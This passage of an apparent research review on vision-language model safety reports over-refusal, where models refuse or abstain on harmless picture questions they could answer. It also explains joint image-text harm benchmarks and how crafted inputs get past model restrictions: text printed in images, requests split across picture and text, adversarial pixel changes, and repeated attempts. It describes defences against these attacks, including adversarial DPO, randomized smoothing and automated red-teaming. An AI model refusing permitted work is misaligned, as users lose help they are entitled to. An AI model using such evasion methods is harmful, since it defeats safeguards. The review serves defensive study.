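Fifteen models answered the handwritten cases. GPT-4V answered 53% of them safely, Gemini 1.5 52% and GPT-4o 51%. The other twelve scored below 50%, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 at 22%.

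Newer scores on SIUO look much better, but they depend heavily on the rater. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a guard model, SingGuard-8B, rated 91% of SIUO answers from Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from 2024, as harmless, and 98% of those from Qwen3-VL-8B. The same guard model rated only 72% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers as harmless on MM-SafetyBench, where the harm is far more obvious. A small model is unlikely to handle subtle harm better than obvious harm, so the guard model probably missed some of the harm in SIUO that arises from the picture and words together. Deng and colleagues used a stricter standard and a stronger rater, and found that only 44% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers to SIUO and HoliSafe, another benchmark, were both fully safe and helpful.

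Half of the situations in MSSBench are harmless, so it can measure over-refusal, unlike SIUO, which contains only cases that call for caution. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) introduced MSSBench, which has 1,960 pairs of a picture and a request, of which 1,200 are questions to a chat assistant and 760 are tasks for an assistant that acts in a physical setting. In the chat part, each question appears with one harmless scene and one dangerous one. The researchers tested five open models along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and used GPT-4o to sort the written answers into safe and unsafe. The models often missed the danger, particularly in the physical tasks, according to the summary in *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025).

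*Think in Safety* (2025) points out that the grading marked some helpful answers to harmless requests as wrong because they also mentioned a risk. One such answer recommended a heavy-duty drill and told the user to put safety first. *Think in Safety* used human raters instead.

Barrios and Barrios give much newer figures for the chat part. They had seven commercial models label each scene as safe or unsafe, so the figures don't cover written answers.

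| Model or rule | Harmless scenes labelled correctly | Dangerous scenes labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.3% | 82.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.5% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81.8% | 49.7% |
| "Longest side over 640 pixels means unsafe" | 93.0% | 71.7% |

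Every model was worse at spotting danger than at recognising harmless scenes, and even the best missed about one dangerous scene in six. The last row shows the results of a rule that uses only the size of the image file. Its overall accuracy of 82.3% is higher than that of every model except Claude Opus 5.5. The rule works because the harmless scenes came from one photograph collection and the dangerous ones came from the web, where the images happened to be larger.

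The models probably don't use this shortcut. Barrios and Barrios selected 88 pairs whose images match in file size. On those pairs the shortcut's accuracy fell to 50%, while no commercial model's overall accuracy changed by more than six points. But a developer who trained a model on data built this way could easily teach it to react to file size, and the model would then score as safer on the benchmark.

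HoliSafe covers joint harm and other combinations in the table. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *HoliSafe* that earlier datasets covered only some of the combinations and often overlooked harm that arises from harmless-looking pairs. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) lists HoliSafe's five categories and draws 2,200 examples from each. It counts refusals in the category where everything is harmless, and harmful answers in the other four.

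HoliSafe leaves out the fourth row of the table, a harmful picture paired with a question the model should answer. A model trained on HoliSafe could therefore learn to object to every harmful picture and still make no errors on HoliSafe's test.

HoliSafe's scores are also weak evidence about whether models combine the picture and the words. When Barrios and Barrios tested fourteen open models on it, labelling accuracy ranged from 51%, close to guessing, to 78%. They then removed the pictures and measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, where guessing gives 50%. One model scored 91% from the text alone, and seven of the fourteen scored higher without the picture than with it. Each safe case in their comparison shares its picture with an unsafe one, so the two differ only in their words.

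VLSU is the most finely labelled of these benchmarks. Palaskar and colleagues at Apple collected 8,187 real photographs, used each only once, and had a model write a request to go with it. Three people then labelled the picture, the text and the combination separately as "safe", "unsafe" or "borderline". Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without any intent to do harm, such as a question about when the events in a violent historical photograph took place. Models should handle such requests with care but still help.

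Seventeen models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the pairs. The researchers broke down the results by combination for five of them. These five labelled about 90% of cases correctly when the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but between 20% and 55% of cases of joint harm. Random guessing among the three labels would be correct about 33% of the time.

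When the researchers merged borderline with safe, the best models reached an F1 score of 74.6, compared with 91 for people. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines how many of the unsafe cases a model catches with how often it is right when it flags one. The best F1 scores on three older benchmarks were all above 95, so doing well on them is little evidence that a model can detect joint harm. All seventeen models are now about a year old or older, and the newer MSSBench figures suggest that the best current models would do better.

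All of these tests use a single request. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) extends the idea to conversations, with 30,080 examples that include safe and unsafe versions of the same scenes. A photograph of a cliff in the first message can make a question about exercise dangerous several messages later, so the model also has to take the earlier image into account.

### Which step fails

Poor vision explains some of the errors. Models did better on MSSBench when the researchers supplied accurate captions, according to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety*. A caption may also help by mentioning the important detail and leaving out most of the others.

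To find errors in combining pictures with text, Palaskar and colleagues had models judge each picture and each text alone as well as together. In 34% of the cases where a model misjudged a pair, it had judged both the picture and the text correctly on their own. The researchers conclude that weak vision can't explain these errors.

That conclusion goes too far, because the 34% may include failures to recognize what is in the picture as well as failures to combine it with the words. In a case of joint harm, the correct label for the picture alone is "safe". A model that detects only grass and sea in the photograph of the cliff can still correctly label it safe, despite missing the cliff. To separate the two kinds of failure, researchers would need to ask the model what is in the picture as well as whether it is safe.

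Palaskar and colleagues also found that models were less accurate on combinations of pictures and text than on either part alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly labelled 72.2% of pictures, 80.6% of texts and 65.4% of combinations. Some drop is expected, because the model can misjudge either part. If its errors on the two parts were independent, it would get both right only 58% of the time (0.722 × 0.806).

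They also told models to assess the picture, then the text, then the two together before giving a verdict. This raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 45.8 to 54.4 and helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B by a similar amount. The two Gemini models and Qwen2.5-VL-32B changed by at most about one point. The weaker models had some ability they weren't using, but the stronger ones evidently needed more than a reminder to look at both the picture and the text.

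The last step accounts for a good share of the errors too, at least in small models. Barrios and Barrios compared how often each of their fourteen open models ranked the dangerous scene in an MSSBench pair above the harmless one with how often it labelled a scene correctly. Qwen3.5-2B ranked 88.0% of pairs correctly but labelled only 69.8% of scenes correctly. They split the gap into three parts:

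ranking rate − accuracy = (best accuracy with any one cut-off − accuracy) + (AUROC − best accuracy) + (ranking rate − AUROC)

AUROC, the measure used in the HoliSafe comparison, is the chance that a random dangerous scene scores higher than a random harmless one. For Qwen3.5-2B, the three parts are 9.3, 6.9 and 2.1 points, which add up to the gap apart from rounding. The model loses the first part by setting the threshold between safe and unsafe in the wrong place, and moving the threshold would recover it. The second part arises because some harmless scenes score higher than some dangerous ones, so no threshold separates them all. The third is ordering that holds only within a pair. For example, a model may correctly rate a cliff edge as riskier than a gym and a rail track as riskier than a rail yard, yet score the gym higher than the track.

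The models' written answers were much worse than their labels. For 150 of the pairs, the researchers had two models answer the request as a user would send it. Qwen3.5-2B warned of some risk in 55% of dangerous scenes and 45% of harmless ones. LFM2.5-VL-3B warned about a quarter of the time, whether or not the scene was dangerous. Yet the same models' scores ranked at least 92% of these pairs correctly.

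Part of this difference arises because only the scoring prompt told the models to think about safety. But users don't give that instruction either. None of the fourteen models has more than 10 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may more reliably warn users when they detect a risk.

### Refusing what should be answered

VLSU also found the opposite error. Models tended to give too severe a label when the picture or the text contained something unsafe, even if the combination was safe or borderline. They treated an educational question about a disturbing historical photograph much like a request to do harm. A model would make both errors if it judged the picture and the text separately and reported the worse of the two judgments. It would miss harm that arises only from the combination, and it would refuse a student's question about a propaganda poster because the poster looks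 unsafe on its own.

MOSSBench, the set of 300 harmless requests used for several of the over-refusal figures in earlier sections, tests for this error specifically. One of its three categories is exaggerated risk, where something in the picture makes a harmless request seem dangerous. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* cautions that people can disagree about examples near the boundary. A refusal rate of a few per cent may therefore reflect a difference of opinion more than a fault in the model.

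In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) used the same request to ask eighteen models to describe images. Each image showed a written instruction, of which 1,200 were harmful and 1,200 harmless. The researchers also made five altered versions of each image, with changes such as rotation or smaller type, which brought the total to 14,400 images. They think the ideal response to a harmful instruction is to describe the image and add a warning, which they call a safe completion.

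By that standard the models did badly. GPT-5-Nano did best, with 12.9% safe completions. The three GPT-5 models averaged 7.9%, and the Qwen models averaged 3.9%. Ren and colleagues' figures suggest that over-refusal, which they present as the problem, doesn't explain the low scores across all the models. GPT-5 described 97.2% of the harmful images directly and refused 2.8%, while GPT-4.1 refused 70.4%. On harmless images, seventeen of the eighteen models refused fewer than 2%, and Llama 4 Scout refused 12.7%.

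The refusal rate on harmful images is also hard to interpret, because the human baseline in the same table scores 100% for both refusals and safe completions. The refusal label must therefore include some answers that helped and warned. For the GPT-5 models, the low scores mostly reflect missing warnings. That may not be a failure, since the user supplied the text and OpenAI's policy makes an exception for content that users supply. A blind user who asks what a leaflet says mainly needs to hear the words, though they might also find a warning useful.

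When a model declines a harmless question about a picture, it might have failed to see the answer, or seen it and withheld it. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) tried to find out which in *When Safety Overrides Vision*. They gave three open models 2,000 ordinary questions from each of three sets, first normally and then with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not visible. Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained without the instruction, but abstained on 32%, 28% and 56% of the questions in the three sets with it. LLaVA-1.6 abstained on at most 13% with the instruction.

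They measured the picture's influence at each layer as

influence = score of the answer's first token with the real picture − score of the same token with a corrupted picture

The influence stayed above zero when models abstained, and Gupta and Chakraborty infer that the models still saw the answer. However, a picture can influence an abstention without revealing the answer. For example, a model may rightly say it can't read a number plate because the picture shows that the plate is blurred.

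Their second experiment is more informative. They computed a refusal direction from abstentions and answers, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it responded. On VQA-v2, a set of everyday questions, Qwen3-VL's abstentions fell from 32% to 9%, its correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and its wrong answers rose from 5% to 10%. So it could probably have answered most of the questions it had declined. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, but correct answers rose by only 27 points and wrong ones by 30. These are yes-or-no questions, so guessing would do about as well. Phi-3-Vision showed the reverse pattern, and its correct answers rose most on POPE.

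Overriding the model's caution revealed real knowledge in some cases and produced guesses in others. The instruction was also about uncertainty, not harm. The study shows that a model can withhold an answer it has seen, but it doesn't show how often this happens when a model refuses because a picture looks dangerous.

### Is the trade-off forced?

Palaskar and colleagues tested whether changing the instructions could reduce over-refusal. They gave two models VLSU's requests, first with an instruction that stressed avoiding harm and then with one that stressed being helpful, and measured how often the models refused.

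| Model and instruction | Safe refused | Borderline refused | Unsafe refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, avoid harm | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, be helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, avoid harm | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, be helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

With the helpful instruction, Gemini 1.5 wrongly refused 52 fewer of every 100 borderline requests, but it failed to refuse 46 of every 100 unsafe requests, up from 9. Across VLSU's mix of requests, that means about 2,400 fewer wrong refusals (counting safe and borderline requests together) and about 1,000 more unsafe requests that the model didn't refuse. Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the requests were about.

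A measure from signal detection theory, which Barrios and Barrios also use, shows whether a model has become better at telling requests apart or has only become less inclined to refuse:

d′ = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of safe requests refused)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0. For Gemini 1.5 with the instruction to avoid harm, d′ is z(0.908) − z(0.347) = 1.33 + 0.39 = 1.72. With the helpful instruction, it is 0.10 + 1.68 = 1.78. These values are almost equal, so the model separated unsafe requests from safe ones about as well under both instructions, and mainly its threshold changed. With borderline requests in place of safe ones, d′ rises from 1.0 to 1.4, so the helpful instruction may have made the model slightly better at telling unsafe requests from borderline ones.

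While d′ stays the same, a developer can reduce one error only by increasing the other. But d′ can change. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B was instructed to be helpful, its d′ fell from 1.69 to 0.94, and it refused more safe requests and fewer unsafe ones. If a change of wording can increase both errors, something can probably reduce both.

Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024 and Google has replaced it several times, so its figures are weak evidence about current models. The newer MSSBench results show that better models can both mislabel fewer harmless scenes and miss fewer dangerous ones, as Claude Opus 5.5 did compared with Muse Spark 1.3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Spark differ more in how readily they label a scene dangerous, since Sonnet mislabelled fewer harmless scenes but missed nearly twice as many dangerous ones. These results measure how models label scenes rather than whether they refuse, so they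 don't directly give a model's over-refusal rate.

A system that catches most dangerous scenes may still reject many harmless ones. Barrios and Barrios averaged the risk scores of two small models and set the threshold so that the pair missed only about 10% of dangerous scenes. At that threshold, the pair let through 65% of the harmless scenes in MSSBench's chat questions and just 20% in its physical tasks. Training has had mixed success in improving this trade-off. In *VSCBench*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in eleven models, using 3,600 pairs that look or read alike but differ in safety. They tried four remedies, and some corrected the models' safety judgements but made the models less useful.

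### Training on the same words with different pictures

Wu and colleagues argue that earlier training data taught models how to respond but not what difference the picture should make. They had an AI model rate the safety of requests from 1 to 5, with and without their pictures. For two earlier datasets, SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V, adding the picture changed the average rating by about 0.2. A model can do well on such data while making little use of the picture.

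ContraSafe-VL contains 53,101 examples, including 10,115 pairs in which the same request appears with one picture that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe. To build a pair, the researchers had a large open model write a request that sounded harmless alone, then had an image editor change the picture to reverse whether the request was safe. They edited some dangerous pictures to make them harmless and some harmless ones to make them dangerous, so that traces of editing wouldn't reveal the label. Three AI judges voted on every result, and the researchers kept a pair only if its two halves got opposite verdicts. Within these pairs, changing the picture shifted the average rating by 1.7 points on the scale from 1 to 5.

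Training uses ordinary DPO on pairs of answers, plus a second loss that compares pairs of pictures:

loss = −log σ( β × [gain(answer, matching picture) − gain(answer, other picture)] )

The gain is the same quantity as in ordinary DPO, but the request and the answer stay fixed while the picture changes. For the answer that suggests star jumps, the matching picture is the gym. If training makes that answer 3 nats more likely beside the gym and 3 nats less likely beside the cliff, the gains differ by 6, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to −log σ(0.6) = 0.44. If it makes the answer 3 nats more likely beside both, the difference is 0 and the loss stays at 0.693. A model therefore can't reduce this loss without using the picture. Cues in the wording, which misled models trained on VLGuard, don't help because the wording is the same for both pictures.

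The loss treats the warning to step back from the edge the same way, but with the pictures swapped, so it favours whichever answer suits the picture rather than caution in general.

Wu and colleagues trained three models this way. The share of harmless answers, averaged over eight sets of unsafe requests, rose from 71.5% to 96.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, from 80.8% to 96.9% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 92.0% to 96.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. General ability changed by about a point or less. Training from the same starting point on each of four other preference datasets gave lower averages in every case, though the closest came within about one point.

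SingGuard-8B, which gave the answers these safety scores, was also one of the three judges that labelled the training pairs. The models may partly have learned to match its judgments, and if it overlooks some harm that comes from the picture and words together, the scores won't reflect it.

The effect on over-refusal is less clear. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that safety preference training can make models refuse more harmless requests than they did originally. They claim that their method balances the two errors better than the other datasets do, not that it lowers both relative to the original model. Their experiments on Qwen2-VL support this claim, because the balance got worse when they removed the contrasting pictures or replaced them with random crops of the originals.

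The results for different amounts of data are the most interesting evidence on whether the two errors can fall together.

| Preference examples | Harmless answers to unsafe requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 4.1% |
| 5,000 | 91.4% | 5.0% |
| 20,000 | 95.9% | 8.9% |
| 30,000 | 96.7% | 8.5% |
| 53,101 | 96.9% | 6.3% |

Up to 20,000 training examples, Qwen2-VL became safer partly by refusing more. With further examples, its refusals of harmless requests fell by more than a quarter while its safety score rose by another point. The model seems to have learned to be cautious first and only later learned when caution was needed. Over-refusal was shown to fall in only one model, on two sets of harmless requests, and the final rate is still higher than it was after 1,000 examples. A developer who stopped at 20,000 examples because the safety score had levelled off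 would have kept the model when its over-refusal was highest.

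## How well restrictions hold against crafted inputs

A crafted input is an image-text input designed to get a restricted answer. Robustness is how safely a model behaves when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Most of the tests described so far used requests that nobody had adjusted to make a particular model fail.

A model can be very safe on average and still not be robust. Suppose it gives a harmful answer to one harmful request in a thousand. Someone who sends such a request at random will almost always get a safe answer, but someone who goes looking for the exception can use it every time they find it. The two measures therefore count different things:

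average safety = share of requests answered safely in the form people ordinarily send them

robustness = share of requests for which no permitted version gets a harmful answer

Anyone testing a model's robustness has to decide what the attacker may change (the text, the picture or both), by how much, and how many times they may try. Robustness figures from tests with different limits aren't comparable.

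Models can be sensitive to irrelevant details even when nobody is attacking them. In 2023, OpenAI's testers showed GPT-4V the flags of several states and asked which state to move to, and it favoured whichever flag came first. An attacker looks for irrelevant details that affect whether the model refuses.

### Three kinds of weakness

Some crafted inputs put written words inside an image. Safety training on ordinary text teaches a model how to respond to text tokens, but words in an image reach it as image tokens. Software that checks only what the user typed will miss them. Models have become fairly good at refusing requests printed in images. Those that Li and colleagues tested refused them almost as often as typed requests, though the printed requests were undisguised.

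Other crafted inputs divide a plainly harmful request between the picture and the text. This resembles joint harm, except that the split is deliberate. Training on text teaches the model to recognise complete harmful requests, and neither part contains one. OpenAI tested GPT-4V for this weakness by replacing words with pictures in its text tests on self-harm and graphic content, as it did with its training data.

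The last kind of crafted input is an image, such as a garden or a bowl of fruit, with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. The image needn't have anything to do with the request. Training on text can't prepare a model for this, because the changes don't correspond to any words. They alter the numbers inside the image encoder and the language model without changing what the picture means to a person.

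### How OpenAI handled screenshots in 2023

Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI turned known text attacks into screenshots to test whether they would work again as images. It noted that simple rules for spotting attacks in text did not work on these screenshots, so it had to rely on the model's own ability to read the image.

OpenAI also added a safeguard outside the model. It used a text recognition tool to extract any writing from the picture, then calculated a moderation score for the extracted words, as it already did for typed ones. Together, the trained model and this refusal system met OpenAI's internal target of refusing 100% of a set of disallowed requests shown as screenshots.

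A perfect score on a finite set doesn't rule out failures, since a model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests. The requests were also fixed in advance. The safeguard depends on the tool and the model reading the same words, but GPT-4V sometimes missed characters or merged neighbouring phrases. OpenAI has since replaced both the model and most of the safeguards around it, but passing a picture's text through an existing text check is still sensible.

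### Why small pixel changes are hard to defend against

Ye and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing text with images. Text is discrete, so an attacker has to swap whole words and can't change a word by 1%. An image is nearly continuous and has very many dimensions.

LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 338,688 values in total. Even if each value could only go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible versions of a single image would have more than 160,000 digits, so a developer can train on only a tiny fraction of them.

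The number of dimensions also helps the attacker because many small changes can add up. Suppose that slightly changing any number in the picture nudges the model towards or away from refusing by the same small amount. Random camera noise pushes in both directions and mostly cancels out. If an attacker chooses each change to push away from refusing, the total effect is about √338,688 ≈ 582 times as large as the typical effect of random changes of the same size. Real models aren't this simple, but the example shows why a model can handle grainy photographs and still fail on a picture that looks cleaner.

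Choosing the directions in which to alter the pixels requires knowledge of the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can calculate these directions. A customer of a commercial service sees only the answers, which makes the task much harder, though Ye and colleagues note that an attacker can work on a substitute model that imitates the real one. They also note that developers commonly leave the image encoder unchanged during later training. In that case, safety training does not change the part of the model that first processes the altered pixels.

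### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training includes the attacker in the training process. Its objective is

min over θ of [ max over δ in Δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

Here x is the input, δ is a change added to it, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that alter no pixel value by more than a fixed amount. The model f_θ has weights θ and should give the answer y. The loss L is high when the model gives y a low probability.

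The inner part of the formula finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Suppose a model gives a one-token refusal a probability of 0.9 for the original picture and 0.1 for the worst altered version. The loss is then 0.11 for the original and 2.30 for the altered version. Ordinary training would change the weights little because it uses only the original picture, whereas adversarial training adjusts them to reduce the larger loss.

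Nobody can check every permitted change, so the inner search finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst one. The model learns to resist the kinds of change that the search finds. The search also runs the model several times for each example, which slows training.

One way to use this idea is to train only the image encoder, so that a slightly altered picture produces nearly the same vectors as the original and the change doesn't affect the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues did this in 2024 with the encoder that LLaVA uses, and the robust version could replace the ordinary one without retraining the rest of the model. It was somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures. A robust encoder also doesn't protect against writing inside a picture, because it passes on legible words as well as any other encoder does.

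Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, instead trained the part of the model that decides what to answer. They changed ordinary DPO in two ways. First, they put the frozen reference copy through adversarial training before using it. Then, for each training pair, they searched for the pixel change that made the rejected, harmful answer most likely, and used the altered picture to calculate each answer's gain:

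gain(y) = log π(y, given the altered picture) − log π_ref(y, given the original picture)

The model therefore has to prefer the safe answer even when the picture steers it towards the harmful one. The training set had only 200 harmful image-text requests and 500 ordinary examples. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The first five rows give the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. Higher is better in the last three.

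| Test | No added training | Supervised safety training | Ordinary DPO | Adversary-Aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel pattern used for every request | 64.5% | 19.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% |
| A separate altered picture for each request | 84.0% | 76.0% | 33.0% | 0.5% |
| Known text attacks printed in the picture | 22.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests from earlier image benchmarks | 55.1% | 10.3% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
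| Known text attacks typed beside a picture | 42.0% | 27.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| Reading text in pictures (OCRBench, of 1,000) | 202 | 201 | 198 | 184 |
| Open questions about pictures (MM-Vet) | 29.9 | 28.6 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Conversation and description (LLaVABench) | 59.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 48.2 |

The column for supervised training shows that a model can be very safe on average and still not be robust. Training on safe answers stopped almost all the printed attacks, but pictures altered separately for each request still worked three times out of four. A developer who tested only the printed attacks would have missed this weakness.

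After training with Adversary-Aware DPO, one of the 200 requests in that row still succeeded as an attack, but the model lost about a fifth of its score on both MM-Vet and LLaVABench. It scored below both alternatives on all three general tests in the table. On a fourth, multiple-choice test, it tied with one and scored slightly below the other. These results don't support the claim in Weng and colleagues' summary that their method beats the alternatives on general usefulness as well as safety. Elsewhere in the paper, they concede that the method can reduce general performance and suggest that the model may have become too conservative with harmless questions.

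Much of the drop in MM-Vet score seems to come from the adversarially trained reference copy. When trained on the altered pictures with an ordinary reference, the model scored 28.9, the same as under ordinary DPO, and attacks using separately altered pictures succeeded 8.5% of the time. For many products that would be the better trade-off. On the newer LLaVA-1.6, however, this version let through 21.3% of the typed text attacks, compared with 8.4% for the full method.

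There is also reason for some caution about the 0.5% figure, because the researchers trained the model against the same general kind of pixel search that they used to test it. They list their reliance on one search method as a limitation. An attacker who knows about the defence could try a different one.

### A defence with a proven bound

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that researchers have broken most defences supported only by tests. Their own method comes with a proof. It makes many copies of the picture and adds different random noise to each. The model answers the request once for each copy, a second model judges whether each answer is harmful, and the majority verdict counts. A small change to the original picture hardly alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

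If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the majority verdict, no pixel change shorter than R can reverse it:

R = σ × z(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and z is the bell-curve function used above to calculate d′. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the picture's pixel values.

Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6 with noise of σ = 0.5. If 100 noisy copies all get harmless answers, we can be 99.9% confident that the probability p of a harmless answer is at least 0.933, which gives a radius R of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If 10,000 copies all get harmless answers, p is at least 0.9993 at the same confidence, and R is 1.60. Their experiments also found that 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000.

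These radii are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.60 spread evenly over an image the size of LLaVA-1.5's input alters each value by 0.0027, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A change of eight levels to every value has a length of about 18 and would still be hard to see. The proof is sound under its assumptions, but it covers only a small part of the changes an attacker could make unnoticed.

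Smoothing is also slow. On four data-centre chips, up to about 50 noisy copies took 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took around 38 seconds. Noise with a strength of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white, so the model is judging pictures that have lost most of their detail. In the safety version, the system produces a verdict of harmful or harmless rather than an answer for the user. One of the four plotted requests got no guarantee because the model mostly gave harmful answers to the noisy copies, and smoothing can prove that refusals are stable only if the model refuses in the first place.

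The proof allows the judge to make mistakes, as long as it errs equally often in both directions and less than half the time. Real judges may not meet this condition. Suppose that only 40% of the answers are harmless, and that the judge labels all of those correctly but mislabels 30% of the harmful ones as harmless. It would then call 58% of all answers harmless, and the system could certify that most answers are harmless when most are harmful.

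The guarantee also assumes that the text stays the same. Seferis and colleagues leave changes to the wording for later work, since words have no obvious equivalent of random pixel noise. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) addresses proofs for mixed kinds of change. For now, nobody can offer commercial users a guarantee that holds when an attacker chooses both the image and the text.

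### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra's restrictions hold against crafted inputs, and its description of these tests doesn't mention images. It separately tested disallowed requests that combine text and images, but doesn't describe those as attempts to get around the restrictions. The results below are therefore good evidence about text and only indirect evidence about images.

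The first test used a fixed set of attacks involving biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by other AI models that had been instructed to break earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. The table gives the share of all the attacks that each model refused. OpenAI doesn't report the two halves separately, so the last column gives the lowest refusal rate Astra could have had on the half from the unused attacker. This is twice the total minus 100, which would be the rate if Astra had refused every attack in the other half.

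| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, minimum on the unfamiliar half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 77.0% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Astra can't simply have memorised the familiar attacker's style. But its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is smaller than it appears, because OpenAI built the test set from attacks meant to break models like Sol, so Sol was almost bound to do badly. OpenAI also says that scores on the set don't represent ordinary use.

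One of the attackers was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections written by GPT-Red. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working. GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks, but it still did very badly on the fixed set above, which contains direct requests for harmful help. The two tests differ in more than one way, but resistance to one kind of attack evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

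SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red, an automated attacker, has limited ability to carry out prompt injections through images. It is also weak at attacks that develop over several exchanges. A model trained against an attacker can learn to resist only the attacks that attacker can carry out, so Astra's training may well have improved its robustness to text attacks more than to image attacks.

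In a second test, attackers could read Astra's replies and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI hadn't used these attackers in training either. It allowed n attempts and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra and GPT-6 Luna both did better than earlier models, although OpenAI acknowledges that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing too much in general.

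### What repeated attempts do to a good score

A budget of attempts can make a good score look poor. If a model has a probability p of responding safely to each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

probability of n safe responses = pⁿ

If a model responds safely to an attack attempt 99% of the time, and attempts are independent, its chance of responding safely to all 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. An attacker who makes 100 attempts would get at least one harmful answer 63% of the time. To have a 99% chance of responding safely to all 100, the model would need to be safe about 99.99% of the time on each.

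Real attempts aren't independent, so the true probability of resisting all 100 can be higher or lower than 37%. Requests differ in difficulty, for example. Suppose the model always resists attacks on half of its requests and fails 2% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 99%, but the probability of resisting 100 attempts on a randomly chosen request is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 57%. In the extreme case, where 1% of requests always fail and the rest never do, that probability stays at 99% however many attempts the attacker makes.

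An attacker who reads each refusal learns something from it, so later attempts may be more likely to work than earlier ones. An attack that works once can also work for other requests, and its inventor can share it with thousands of people, who then need only one attempt each. The provider learns from the attempts too, and may suspend an account after the first few. A per-attempt score captures none of this, so OpenAI was right to measure success over a budget of attempts directly.

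Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a set of 1,810 prompt injections against Astra. An attacker who could try each scenario 15 times had an estimated 8.5% chance of getting through at least once. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 27.0%. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, those figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, which would both look excellent if reported alone.

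### Do fixed tests overstate robustness?

Critics of fixed test sets argue that real attackers aren't limited to the attacks in the set. Developers can train against attacks like those in the set, which raises the score more than it raises robustness. The results for LLaVA-1.5 support this, since supervised training looked nearly perfect against known printed attacks but failed against images altered for that specific model.

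A fixed set can also make a model look worse than it is. The 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol would be far too low as an estimate of how often it refuses ordinary requests about dangerous biology. Fixed sets let developers compare models on identical inputs and check that a new model still resists old attacks, but they can't show how a model would fare against someone who has studied it.

Developers reply that the model is only one layer of protection. OpenAI ran the tests in the table without the classifiers it uses in its products. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model and later detection of misuse as parts of a single defence against cyber misuse. The point is fair, because if 8.5% of attacks get past the model and a filter catches nine in ten of those, fewer than 1% of attacks succeed.

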